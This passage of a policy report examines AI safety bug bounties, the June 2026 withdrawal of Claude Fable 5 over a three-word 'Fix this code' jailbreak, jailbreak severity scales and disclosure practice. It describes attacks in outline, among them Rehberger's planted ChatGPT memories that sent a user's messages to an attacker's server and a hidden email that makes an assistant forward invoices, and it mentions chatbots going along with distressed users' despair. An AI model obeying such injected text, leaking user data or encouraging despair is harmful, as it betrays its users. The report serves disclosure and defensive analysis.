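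The safety bounty's rewards look low by comparison. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reported a maximum of $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem submitted with recommended fixes. Yet a prompt injection that makes an agent send out its user's mailbox may do as much damage as a web bug that exposes the user's chats. The safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a researcher's pay may depend heavily on which team takes the case.

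### The argument over jailbreaks

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounties because model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to its programme rules. Fixing them often takes substantial research, so OpenAI asks people to report them through a separate feedback form, without payment. The safety bounty follows a similar principle in that OpenAI wants to reward bug fixes and won't pay for general suggestions to improve its products, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

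Jailbreaks also have endless variants, so a bounty that paid for every success would mainly encourage people to reword old attacks. Paying for the 62,000 successful attacks in Gray Swan's 2025 contest would have cost about $15.5 million at $250 each, the minimum reward in OpenAI's safety bounty.

But a flaw can be serious even if it has no neat fix. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, argues that jailbreaks matter more now that models can find bugs and write complex exploits, because a jailbreak gives an attacker those abilities. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that many people already post jailbreaks on social media for fun. An unpaid feedback form offers them little compared with the attention they can get by posting publicly, but a reward might persuade some of them to report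 privately first.

As an exception to this exclusion, OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Its safe harbour also covers people who study model behaviour within its rules, even when it won't pay them. These exceptions are little help when a chatbot goes along with a distressed user's despair, because the harm is direct but nobody can give OpenAI a short list of steps to stop it.

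A company can use a private bounty to pay for jailbreaks without paying for endless variants. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted researchers receive a fixed set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers. They must find a new technique that works across a wide range of questions, and they earn nothing for rewording an old attack. Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. After a repair, it can rerun the same questions to see how much the technique still extracts.

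OpenAI has a similar private programme for biology. In July 2026 it made the programme permanent and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000, and it may pay smaller sums for partial success (OpenAI, 2026). Both companies require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic forbids them to publish jailbreaks without its consent, even after the jailbreaks have been fixed.

When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it extended this approach beyond biology by inviting security researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, another bounty platform. It also accepts reports of universal biology jailbreaks found on social media or other public forums, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. This helps because people who notice a jailbreak online often didn't invent it.

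There is a strong case for excluding jailbreaks from a public bounty that pays per successful prompt, because the variants are endless. A fixed test solves that problem, so endless variants are a weak reason for having no paid channel at all. A company could apply the same method to self-harm by writing a set of difficult conversations and paying for newly discovered conditions that reliably make the model respond badly. Graders would need clinical knowledge, but the biology bounties also need expert graders.

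### What a researcher can expect to earn

A high top reward doesn't mean that looking for flaws pays well. Most searches fail, and normally only the first person to report a flaw is paid. Suppose that *m* people each spend 40 hours looking for one flaw, and each has an independent chance *a* of finding it. If the reward is *R* and the successful searchers are equally likely to report first, each person's expected reward is

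*R* × [1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ] / *m*.

With a reward of $30,000 and a 30% chance of success, which are both generous assumptions, the results are as follows.

| People searching | Chance that someone reports the flaw | Expected reward per person | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $9,000 | $225 |
| 5 | 83% | about $4,990 | $125 |
| 10 | 97% | about $2,920 | $73 |
| 20 | 99.9% | about $1,500 | $37 |

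Each extra person searching for the same flaw lowers the expected reward for the others and, after the first few, adds little to the company's chance of hearing about it. A researcher therefore does better with a new feature that few people have examined. OpenAI strengthens this incentive with a bonus for recent features, and it plans pools of money for short campaigns on new launches. These payments help the company if new code has more undiscovered flaws, but they make old features with subtle problems less attractive to researchers.

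Typical rewards are also far below the maximum. Quinn reports that OpenAI's security bounty paid an average of $590.95 over three months in early 2026. At that average, the lone searcher in the table would expect about $177, or $4 an hour. The comparison is a little unfair because most paid reports probably concern minor bugs that take less than a week to find, and OpenAI has since raised its rewards.

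Criminals may offer more than a company's bounty for a serious flaw, or make more by using it themselves. The company doesn't necessarily have to match them, because honest researchers also value legal safety, public credit and future work. Money matters most to people who are undecided about whether to report a flaw. Bounties can also attract skilled people who would otherwise test another company's products, and there are probably more of them than would-be criminals.

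Private bounties admit only selected applicants, usually with relevant experience. That saves reviewers' time, but it may exclude people like the Melbourne lawyer who did so well in Gray Swan's contest. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests a trial environment without sensitive information, where people without credentials could show what they can do. This would cost the company little if software did the first round of grading.

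### When AI writes the reports

In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty. Clubic attributes this to a growing number of unreliable reports, some of them AI-generated. A false report can take seconds to write and an hour to disprove, and the sender loses nothing if it is rejected.

A flood of reports can reduce the number of real flaws a company learns about. Suppose a bounty receives 40 reports a month, ten of them valid, and its team has just enough time to check them all, so it finds all ten. AI tools then raise the monthly total to 300 reports, 20 of them valid. The team can still check only 40, and if it picks them at random, it will find fewer than three valid ones on average.

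Companies respond by asking researchers to do more of the checking. Anthropic's security bounty pays nothing for a report that lacks enough detail to reproduce the problem. OpenAI pays a quality bonus for a reliable proof of concept, a working demonstration that shows engineers when the bug can be exploited and what damage it can do. According to Clubic, OpenAI has not explicitly presented this policy as a response to AI-written reports.

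These rules suit conventional software, where a reviewer can run the demonstration and see whether it works. They are riskier for AI flaws, because they also screen out people like Uzonyi, who saw a problem once and could not reproduce it. A small separate queue for suspected leaks of other people's data, with reviewers who can read the logs, would reduce that risk without opening the whole bounty to vague reports.

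AI also finds real bugs, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic sees the same ones rediscovered more often as models improve. Anthropic was describing flaws that it reports to other software makers, but bounty hunters with similar tools will probably lose more rewards to whoever reports first. They also compete with the company's own engineers. Pogorelec describes OpenAI's Defense Factory, in which engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. If insiders remove the easy bugs first, outsiders will need larger rewards to keep looking for the difficult ones.

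### What the results show

OpenAI's security bounty has produced a steady supply of valid reports. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* gives 209 rewarded submissions by March 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* gives a total of 409 a year later. The rate rose from about nine a month to about 17. OpenAI had raised its top reward fivefold in March 2025, which may have contributed to the increase. The size of its effect is unclear from these figures, because ChatGPT's weekly users also more than doubled during 2025 and OpenAI launched several new products.

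The safety bounty has paid for far fewer reports. Quinn counted two within days of its launch, at an average of $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later counted six, with a recent average of $250. Its explanation is that OpenAI's systems are probably already robust, but it also considers that too few people may know about the bounty or that OpenAI may interpret the rules narrowly to save money. Low rewards may also have discouraged people. Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations are right without knowing how many reports were submitted and why OpenAI rejected the ones it did.

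Anthropic's private bounties provide better evidence because the company has published how long people tried. The top reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by March 2026. Nobody fully broke the first prototype of Anthropic's classifiers. Testers spent roughly 1,736 hours on the latest production version and found only one serious flaw. Even if that flaw had earned the current maximum, the reward would have been only about $20 per hour of testing.

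An unclaimed prize may therefore mean that the safeguard is strong, or that skilled people have found better-paid work. If a larger reward also goes unclaimed, that is stronger evidence that the safeguard works, which is a good argument for OpenAI's increase to $50,000. Bounties also miss flaws that other testers find, such as the universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's two-stage classifiers found by experts outside its programme.

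Companies could estimate how many flaws remain from duplicate reports, which they now treat as a nuisance. Customers can't work this out from the number of rewards or the speed of repairs. Suppose a company's staff find 60 flaws, outsiders find 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The staff have found 24 of the outsiders' 40, or 60%. If they found the same share of all flaws, the total would be 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two groups together have found 76, so about 24 remain undiscovered. If only eight flaws appeared on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 300, with 208 undiscovered.

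The method assumes that the two groups search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both groups find the easy ones first, especially if they use the same AI tools, which makes the estimate too low. It would still be much more informative than a total of rewarded reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have both lists for their own products and could publish the overlap without revealing any flaws.

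## How serious is a jailbreak, and who decides?

In their biology bounty programs, Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal jailbreaks but not narrow ones, so someone has to judge how much a technique unlocks. In June 2026, Anthropic, Amazon and the American government disagreed on this question, and the dispute led to a newly released model being taken off the market.

### From release to withdrawal

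Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, after testers had found no universal jailbreak. The company gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

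A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several agents to craft prompts and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It said Pliny had persuaded the model not to refuse but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a screenshot alone does not show which model wrote the answer.

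In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) writes for 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI systems and sells a jailbreak scanner, so it gains customers if jailbreaks worry people. Hall reports that 0DIN tried its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and 11 worked on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say what the 11 jailbreaks unlocked, and the test of Fable 5 ended early. The figures suggest that Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, but they don't show much about how dangerous the remaining jailbreaks were. Hall also blames Pliny's jailbreak for the government's order, whereas Anthropic and the press trace the order to Amazon.

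On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which follows the *Wall Street Journal*, names Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the Treasury Secretary among those involved. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Events then moved quickly on Friday 12 June:

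- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
- At 1 p.m. Eastern time, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details.
- At 5.21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees.
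- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5, because Anthropic could not check nationality and had to suspend everyone.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In her blog post, as described by Fortune (2026), she summed up the technique in three words, "Fix this code." Fable 5 then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

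That last detail appears in Anthropic's post of 30 June but not in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order. The statement described a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The exploit code matters because Anthropic says it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. Anthropic still called the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

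Anthropic mainly argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Kimi is the most important comparison because it is an open model that people can run themselves, so withdrawing Fable 5 could not remove any capability that attackers already had through Kimi.

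However, these tests used the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so they show that the results were unremarkable but not what the same request would have produced on more difficult code. Anthropic says Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. A more informative test would apply the technique to software with flaws that only Mythos has found and count how many Fable 5 finds. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test.

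The government explained the controls mainly through officials' remarks. White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls (Fortune, 2026). Another official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level. The official said models at or above that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own defences.

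Officials may have had a more alarming reason for the order. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. Semafor relied on unnamed sources, and it was unclear what evidence officials had. Real attacks would make the order easier to understand, but they would not show that Fable 5 had helped more than other models could.

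Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. It is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Her expertise is independent, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most but admitted that it knew very little about the details.

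Anthropic looked at what this bypass added to attackers' abilities, while the official who spoke to Axios looked at how dangerous the model behind the safeguards was. Even a small gap in Mythos's safeguards is alarming by the official's measure. Although the export controls targeted only Anthropic, UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April was far more serious by Anthropic's measure, because it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test.

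On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about Amazon's examples, and a sudden withdrawal looks excessive. But the government was legitimately concerned about what else the technique might reveal, and a list of easy vulnerabilities could not settle that question. Anthropic objected that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, developers could hardly release any new models. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

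### The repair and its price

By 18 June, Anthropic and the US government were working on a common way to judge jailbreaks, according to *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet Компьютерное Обозрение that cites Politico. They had agreed that the government had no clear way to assess such an incident. Anthropic sent researchers and security specialists to the Commerce Department to work on fixes.

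On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It says that when the technique does get through, the answer may lack the detail an attacker needs. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

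The 99% figure applies to the technique in the report, and an attacker can try others. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which are among the main reasons people pay for the model, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

Fable 5 sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. For the examples in Amazon's report, the repair therefore changed which model answered but probably not what an attacker could learn. The repair offers more protection if the technique could also have uncovered flaws that only Fable 5 can find, which Anthropic's published tests don't rule out. If Anthropic is right that no such danger existed, the repair caused false alarms for programmers and added little safety.

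### Anthropic's scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), that it had developed with its Glasswing partners. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
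|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Nothing new | Expert-level results, or a large boost to experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works almost at once, for someone with little skill |
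| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the grader adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which a reviewer may raise but not lower. Reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous result, a flaw that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other flaws that makes the total risk materially worse.

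Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, like those in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

A third example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging software Log4j. It let an attacker take over a server by getting the server to log a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines one jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell just before then, and another that does so today.

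| | December 2021, before disclosure | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
| What attackers can use instead | No known tool or model finds it | Every scanner detects it |
| Capability gain | Large | Zero |
| Rating | Above CJS-0 | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both cases. In 2021 that would have given the attacker a secret way into a vast number of servers, but today it gives the attacker information that any scanner could provide.

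By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right about the other models. It would score highly for ease, since it needs only three words, and for discoverability, since the words are now public. But those scores would count only if the technique gave attackers an advantage, and even a slight one would make them count in full. The dispute between Anthropic and the government would therefore be about the score for capability gain.

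### Who sets the baseline?

To score capability gain, a grader has to decide what attackers can already do. Anthropic's draft compares what a jailbreak gives attackers with what they can get from scanners, public exploit tools and other public resources, but this still leaves the grader some difficult choices.

One question is whether the baseline should include other companies' models after someone has jailbroken them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, reports that testers ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. If the baseline includes everything that such jailbreaks unlock, a company with strong safeguards could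 rate jailbreaks of its own models as minor because its competitors' safeguards are poor.

This creates a problem for the industry as a whole. Suppose four companies' models all share a flaw that helps attackers write malware. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to what the other three provide, so each rates the flaw's severity at zero and none has a strong reason to fix it. But if all four fixed it, attackers would lose that help. An open model that provides the same help is different, because its developer cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

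The comparison should also include the time and resources each model needs. One model may find a vulnerability in an hour, while another may need a month of expert guidance to find the same one. According to Mitchell, Anthropic's draft counts a large saving of time, expertise or resources as a gain. Anthropic's published tests for Amazon's report show only whether each model could find the flaws, not how much effort it took.

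A moving baseline makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw a single product, because withdrawal helps only if attackers have no good substitute. But it is a bad way to track total danger over time. As more capable models come out, the same jailbreak scores lower, even though attackers can do more. To track total danger, a regulator would need a second measure with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

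### Does it make sense to add the scores?

Adding is reasonable if each point on an axis multiplies the risk by some factor, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers:

log(risk) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability).

A severity score that adds up points needs a special rule for jailbreaks that add nothing to an attacker's abilities. Such a jailbreak adds no risk, however easy it is to use, but without the rule it would still score points for ease.

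The other condition is that a point is worth the same on every axis, and there is no evidence yet that it is. In this invented example, each axis runs from 0 to 3.

| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular prompt that helps a little with many tasks | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| A secret, awkward technique that unlocks expert-level attacks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

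If every point triples the risk, the popular prompt is 3⁵, or 243, times as dangerous as the secret technique. But if each point of capability gain multiplies the risk by 30 and each of the other points only doubles it, the secret technique is about seven times as dangerous as the popular prompt, although its sum is half as large. Anthropic's reviewers could raise the secret technique's rating by hand, but the final rating would then depend more on their judgement than on the formula.

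Discoverability causes another difficulty because it depends on what the finder of the jailbreak does next. A secret technique scores zero on that axis, and a published one gets the maximum. This fairly measures the current danger, but a low score may last only while the technique stays secret, and a company that relies on it may delay a repair it will soon need.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 using a weighted sum. A quarter of the score depends on the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, and 15% on the share of models. The remaining 60% is split equally between how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. Suppose jailbreaks are tested on ten models from five vendors. A jailbreak that affects only the most capable model but gets full marks for subjects and danger scores 6.65, while one that affects all ten but gets half marks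 for subjects and danger scores 7.0. This ranking makes sense for someone who buys models from many vendors, but a government worried about Mythos would probably rank the first jailbreak higher.

### The comparison with CVSS

The software industry already has a standard measure of severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. The basic score combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much damage it can do to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

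EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, scores 7.5 under version 3.1 of CVSS in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. It gets about 3.9 points for ease of exploitation, because the attack works over a network without special conditions, privileges or any action by the victim, and about 3.6 for a serious loss of confidentiality. CVSS multiplies the factors for ease together before adding the impact, and a flaw with no impact scores zero.

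The basic CVSS score doesn't compare a flaw with other ways of attacking the system. Log4Shell scored 10 in 2021 and still does, although every scanner can now find it. A company with an unpatched server needs to know that the flaw is as damaging as ever. CJS rates the help a model gives an attacker, which can become worthless while the flaw remains dangerous.

CVSS scores are also easier for outsiders to check than jailbreak ratings. Anyone with a good description of a flaw can choose the values and redo the arithmetic, and can see why Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher than the government's database did. Someone checking a jailbreak's rating would need the technique, the model, a range of other models for comparison, and the skill to judge whether the output would help an expert. Results can also vary between attempts.

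Who grades a jailbreak matters more than who grades a software bug. Developers know their models best and have to decide within hours whether to act, so they need to make the first assessment. But a low rating can keep a valuable product on sale, and Anthropic's rule against lowering the provisional level does not stop a company from giving low initial scores on the four axes. For serious cases, a body such as CAISI or UK AISI could grade the jailbreak separately and publish its score beside the developer's, along with the tools each used for comparison. In June, such a score would have given officials firmer evidence than calls from rival companies and Anthropic's own assurances.

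### From Anthropic's draft to an industry proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum's framework has nearly the same four axes, each scored from 0 to 3, and a baseline that moves as models improve.

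The Forum uses the score for capability gain to set both a floor and a ceiling for the other axes, which should stop a popular but almost useless prompt from getting a top rating. A score of 3 means that the jailbroken model is about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. Usually only the developer and a few trusted testers can run the version without safeguards, so independent researchers would struggle to check the highest scores. A zero means that a company can handle the jailbreak through its usual policies and security ratings, though the Forum stresses that it may still be harmful.

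The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari says in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework against different jailbreaks. Neither Kumari nor Tom's Hardware names a company or government that has adopted it. Several of the largest developers therefore share a proposal but have not agreed on a rule for when a model should be taken off the market because of a jailbreak.

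Kumari reports that Microsoft, one of the Forum's founding companies, says incidents should be judged by their consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The Forum's four axes rate what a technique gets out of a model, but they don't account for what a particular customer has connected to it. CVSS lets an organisation adjust the base score for its own systems. A bank that has given a model access to its payment software would need a similar adjustment before it could use a jailbreak rating to decide whether to switch the model off.

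## When are flaws and incidents disclosed, and to whom?

Rating a flaw helps a company decide how fast to act, but someone also has to decide who else to tell and when. Software companies and security researchers settled on customs for disclosing flaws long ago, but they fit AI models badly. Governments have also begun to require developers to report the worst incidents, mostly in confidence.

### How disclosure works for ordinary software

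Suppose a researcher finds that a web server leaks its users' passwords. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the vendor privately and they agree on a date when she may publish, with 90 days a common limit. The vendor releases a fix, so customers can protect themselves by the time they learn of the flaw. If the vendor ignores her, she publishes at the deadline anyway, because otherwise vendors could postpone repairs indefinitely.

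When a flaw is in a component that dozens of vendors use, the researcher can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the vendors and tries to get them to publish at the same time. Otherwise the first vendor to announce its fix would show attackers how to break into the other vendors' products.

A CVE number gives everyone dealing with a flaw one name for it. EchoLeak's number, CVE-2025-32711, consists of a year and a serial number. Its catalogue entry names the product, describes the weakness and, as is usual for CVE entries, lists the affected versions, so a company can check the catalogue against the software it runs. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the numbers, and large vendors are often the authorities for their own products. A vendor may therefore decide whether a flaw in its own product counts as a vulnerability.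 A researcher who disagrees can appeal within the CVE programme.

### Where AI flaws don't fit

EchoLeak fitted the catalogue fairly well because it leaked data from an identifiable product. Microsoft gave it a catalogue number even though customers did not need to install a fix. A chatbot's tendency to go along with a user's despair does not belong in the catalogue because it is not a security breach. Jailbreaks are also hard to fit in, since the user is the one who gets past the safeguards and the system may not leak any data.

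Even when a flaw qualifies, there may be no fixed version to list. An entry for a web server can list version 2.4 as safe, but an entry for a model might have to include a warning that an attack's success rate has only fallen from 10% to 1%, and that the vendor may change the model again next week without a new version number. The same attack may also work on models from several companies that share no code.

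Vendors and researchers can also disagree about whether there is a vulnerability. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a web page or document could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which then carried them into later conversations. By his account, he reported this to OpenAI in May, and the company closed the report because it considered the problem a safety issue rather than a security issue. He then built a demonstration in which a planted memory made ChatGPT's Mac app keep sending the user's messages and its own replies to a server he controlled. In September OpenAI blocked this method of extracting data, though untrusted text could still plant memories, and Rehberger published his findings.

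OpenAI had some reason to reject Rehberger's first report, because a false memory alone doesn't steal data. But an attacker needs both a way to insert instructions and a way to get data out, and a company that dismisses the first until someone demonstrates the second gives attackers time to find the second themselves. Rehberger kept working until he had shown both. Someone with less time or skill might have stopped after the first rejection, or published in frustration.

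### Three proposals

Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed three remedies in 2025. Some co-authors were from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell reporting services and would gain business from the remedies. Others were from Google and Microsoft, which would have to handle the reports.

The first is a standard form, which Longpre and Appel describe in their summary. It covers the system, the time, the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. A completed form for the hypothetical email assistant might look like this.

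| Part of the report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System | Email assistant, with the model's name and the date |
| Time | 3 March, 14.05 to 15.20 |
| Flaw | Hidden text in an incoming message makes the assistant forward invoices |
| How to reproduce it | The full message, the user's request and the settings |
| Policy violated | The vendor's promise not to send files without the user's consent |
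| Frequency | 7 of 100 attempts |
| Tags | Prompt injection, data leak, may affect other assistants |

The frequency tells a reviewer how many times to try the attack before closing the report as impossible to reproduce.

The second proposal is that developers open their reporting programmes to safety flaws as well as security bugs, and promise safe harbour. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and either term, read broadly, could cover ordinary testing. Under a safe harbour, the company publishes rules for researchers and agrees not to take legal action against them without evidence that they broke the rules. Longpre and Appel also want researchers to be able to report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer fixes the flaw, which an email address alone does not allow.

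But a company's promise binds only that company. A researcher who tests an email assistant may also touch the mail provider's servers and a connector that a third firm wrote, and either of those firms could still object.

The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It would receive reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, companies that build applications, services that host models, and government agencies. It would set the delay before a sensitive flaw is made public and handle requests to extend it. For an attack that transfers between models, the center could save a researcher from guessing which of hundreds of products to test and whom to contact at each.

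Companies have gone furthest with the second proposal. OpenAI has a safe harbour, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer bounties for some AI flaws. Their programmes are narrower than the one Longpre proposes, and a researcher who finds a flaw in all three companies' models still has to deal with each company separately.

Coordination has progressed less. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the jailbreak rating framework, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities with one another, but that does little for a startup outside the Forum. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse, which could handle some of the coordination. A clearinghouse limited to vulnerabilities would leave out flaws such as bad advice on self-harm.

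### Publish or wait?

Publishing a flaw lets customers protect themselves and puts pressure on the vendor, but it also reveals the attack to people who would never have found it. Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends mainly on how quickly someone can repair the flaw.

Let attackers succeed *a* times a day while the flaw is secret and *ka* times a day once it is public. If the repair takes *S* days in secret and *P* days in public, publishing at once reduces the total number of attacks only if

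*k* × *P* < *S*.

In this invented example, publication makes attacks ten times as common, and a vendor under no pressure takes 300 days to act.

| Choice | Days until the repair | Successful attacks per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the vendor and never publish | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Publish at once | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Tell the vendor, who repairs the flaw just before a 90-day deadline | 90 | 1 | 90 |

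Coordinated disclosure does best here because the vendor has a deadline for fixing the flaw, and secrecy in the meantime keeps more attackers from learning about it. But the calculation assumes that the fix works. If the vendor can only halve the success rate, attackers will succeed five times a day indefinitely after publication, compared with once a day before. The usual argument for a fixed deadline is therefore weaker for a jailbreak or a prompt injection than for a bug in a web server.

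Developers rely on this argument when they withhold the details of attacks or bind bounty participants to secrecy. Longpre and Appel also accept that early publication can be dangerous when a flaw transfers between systems. Unlike the companies, they want the public to find out eventually, and they want a body that doesn't sell the product to decide when.

Bugs also stay secret for less time than they used to, now that AI tools help other people find them. Anthropic has cut the deadline it gives other software makers for serious bugs to 30 days.

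A vendor can publish much about a flaw without publishing the attack itself. For example, customers of an email assistant need to know that a stranger's message can make the assistant leak their files, how often the attack still works after the repair, and that they can prevent it by setting the assistant to ignore outside mail. They don't need the wording of the message, though an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the method from a description alone.

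### What the law requires

When disclosure is voluntary, developers can say nothing, so the European Union and three American states have passed laws on reporting incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compares several of these laws.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act says have "systemic risk".

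California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarises as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
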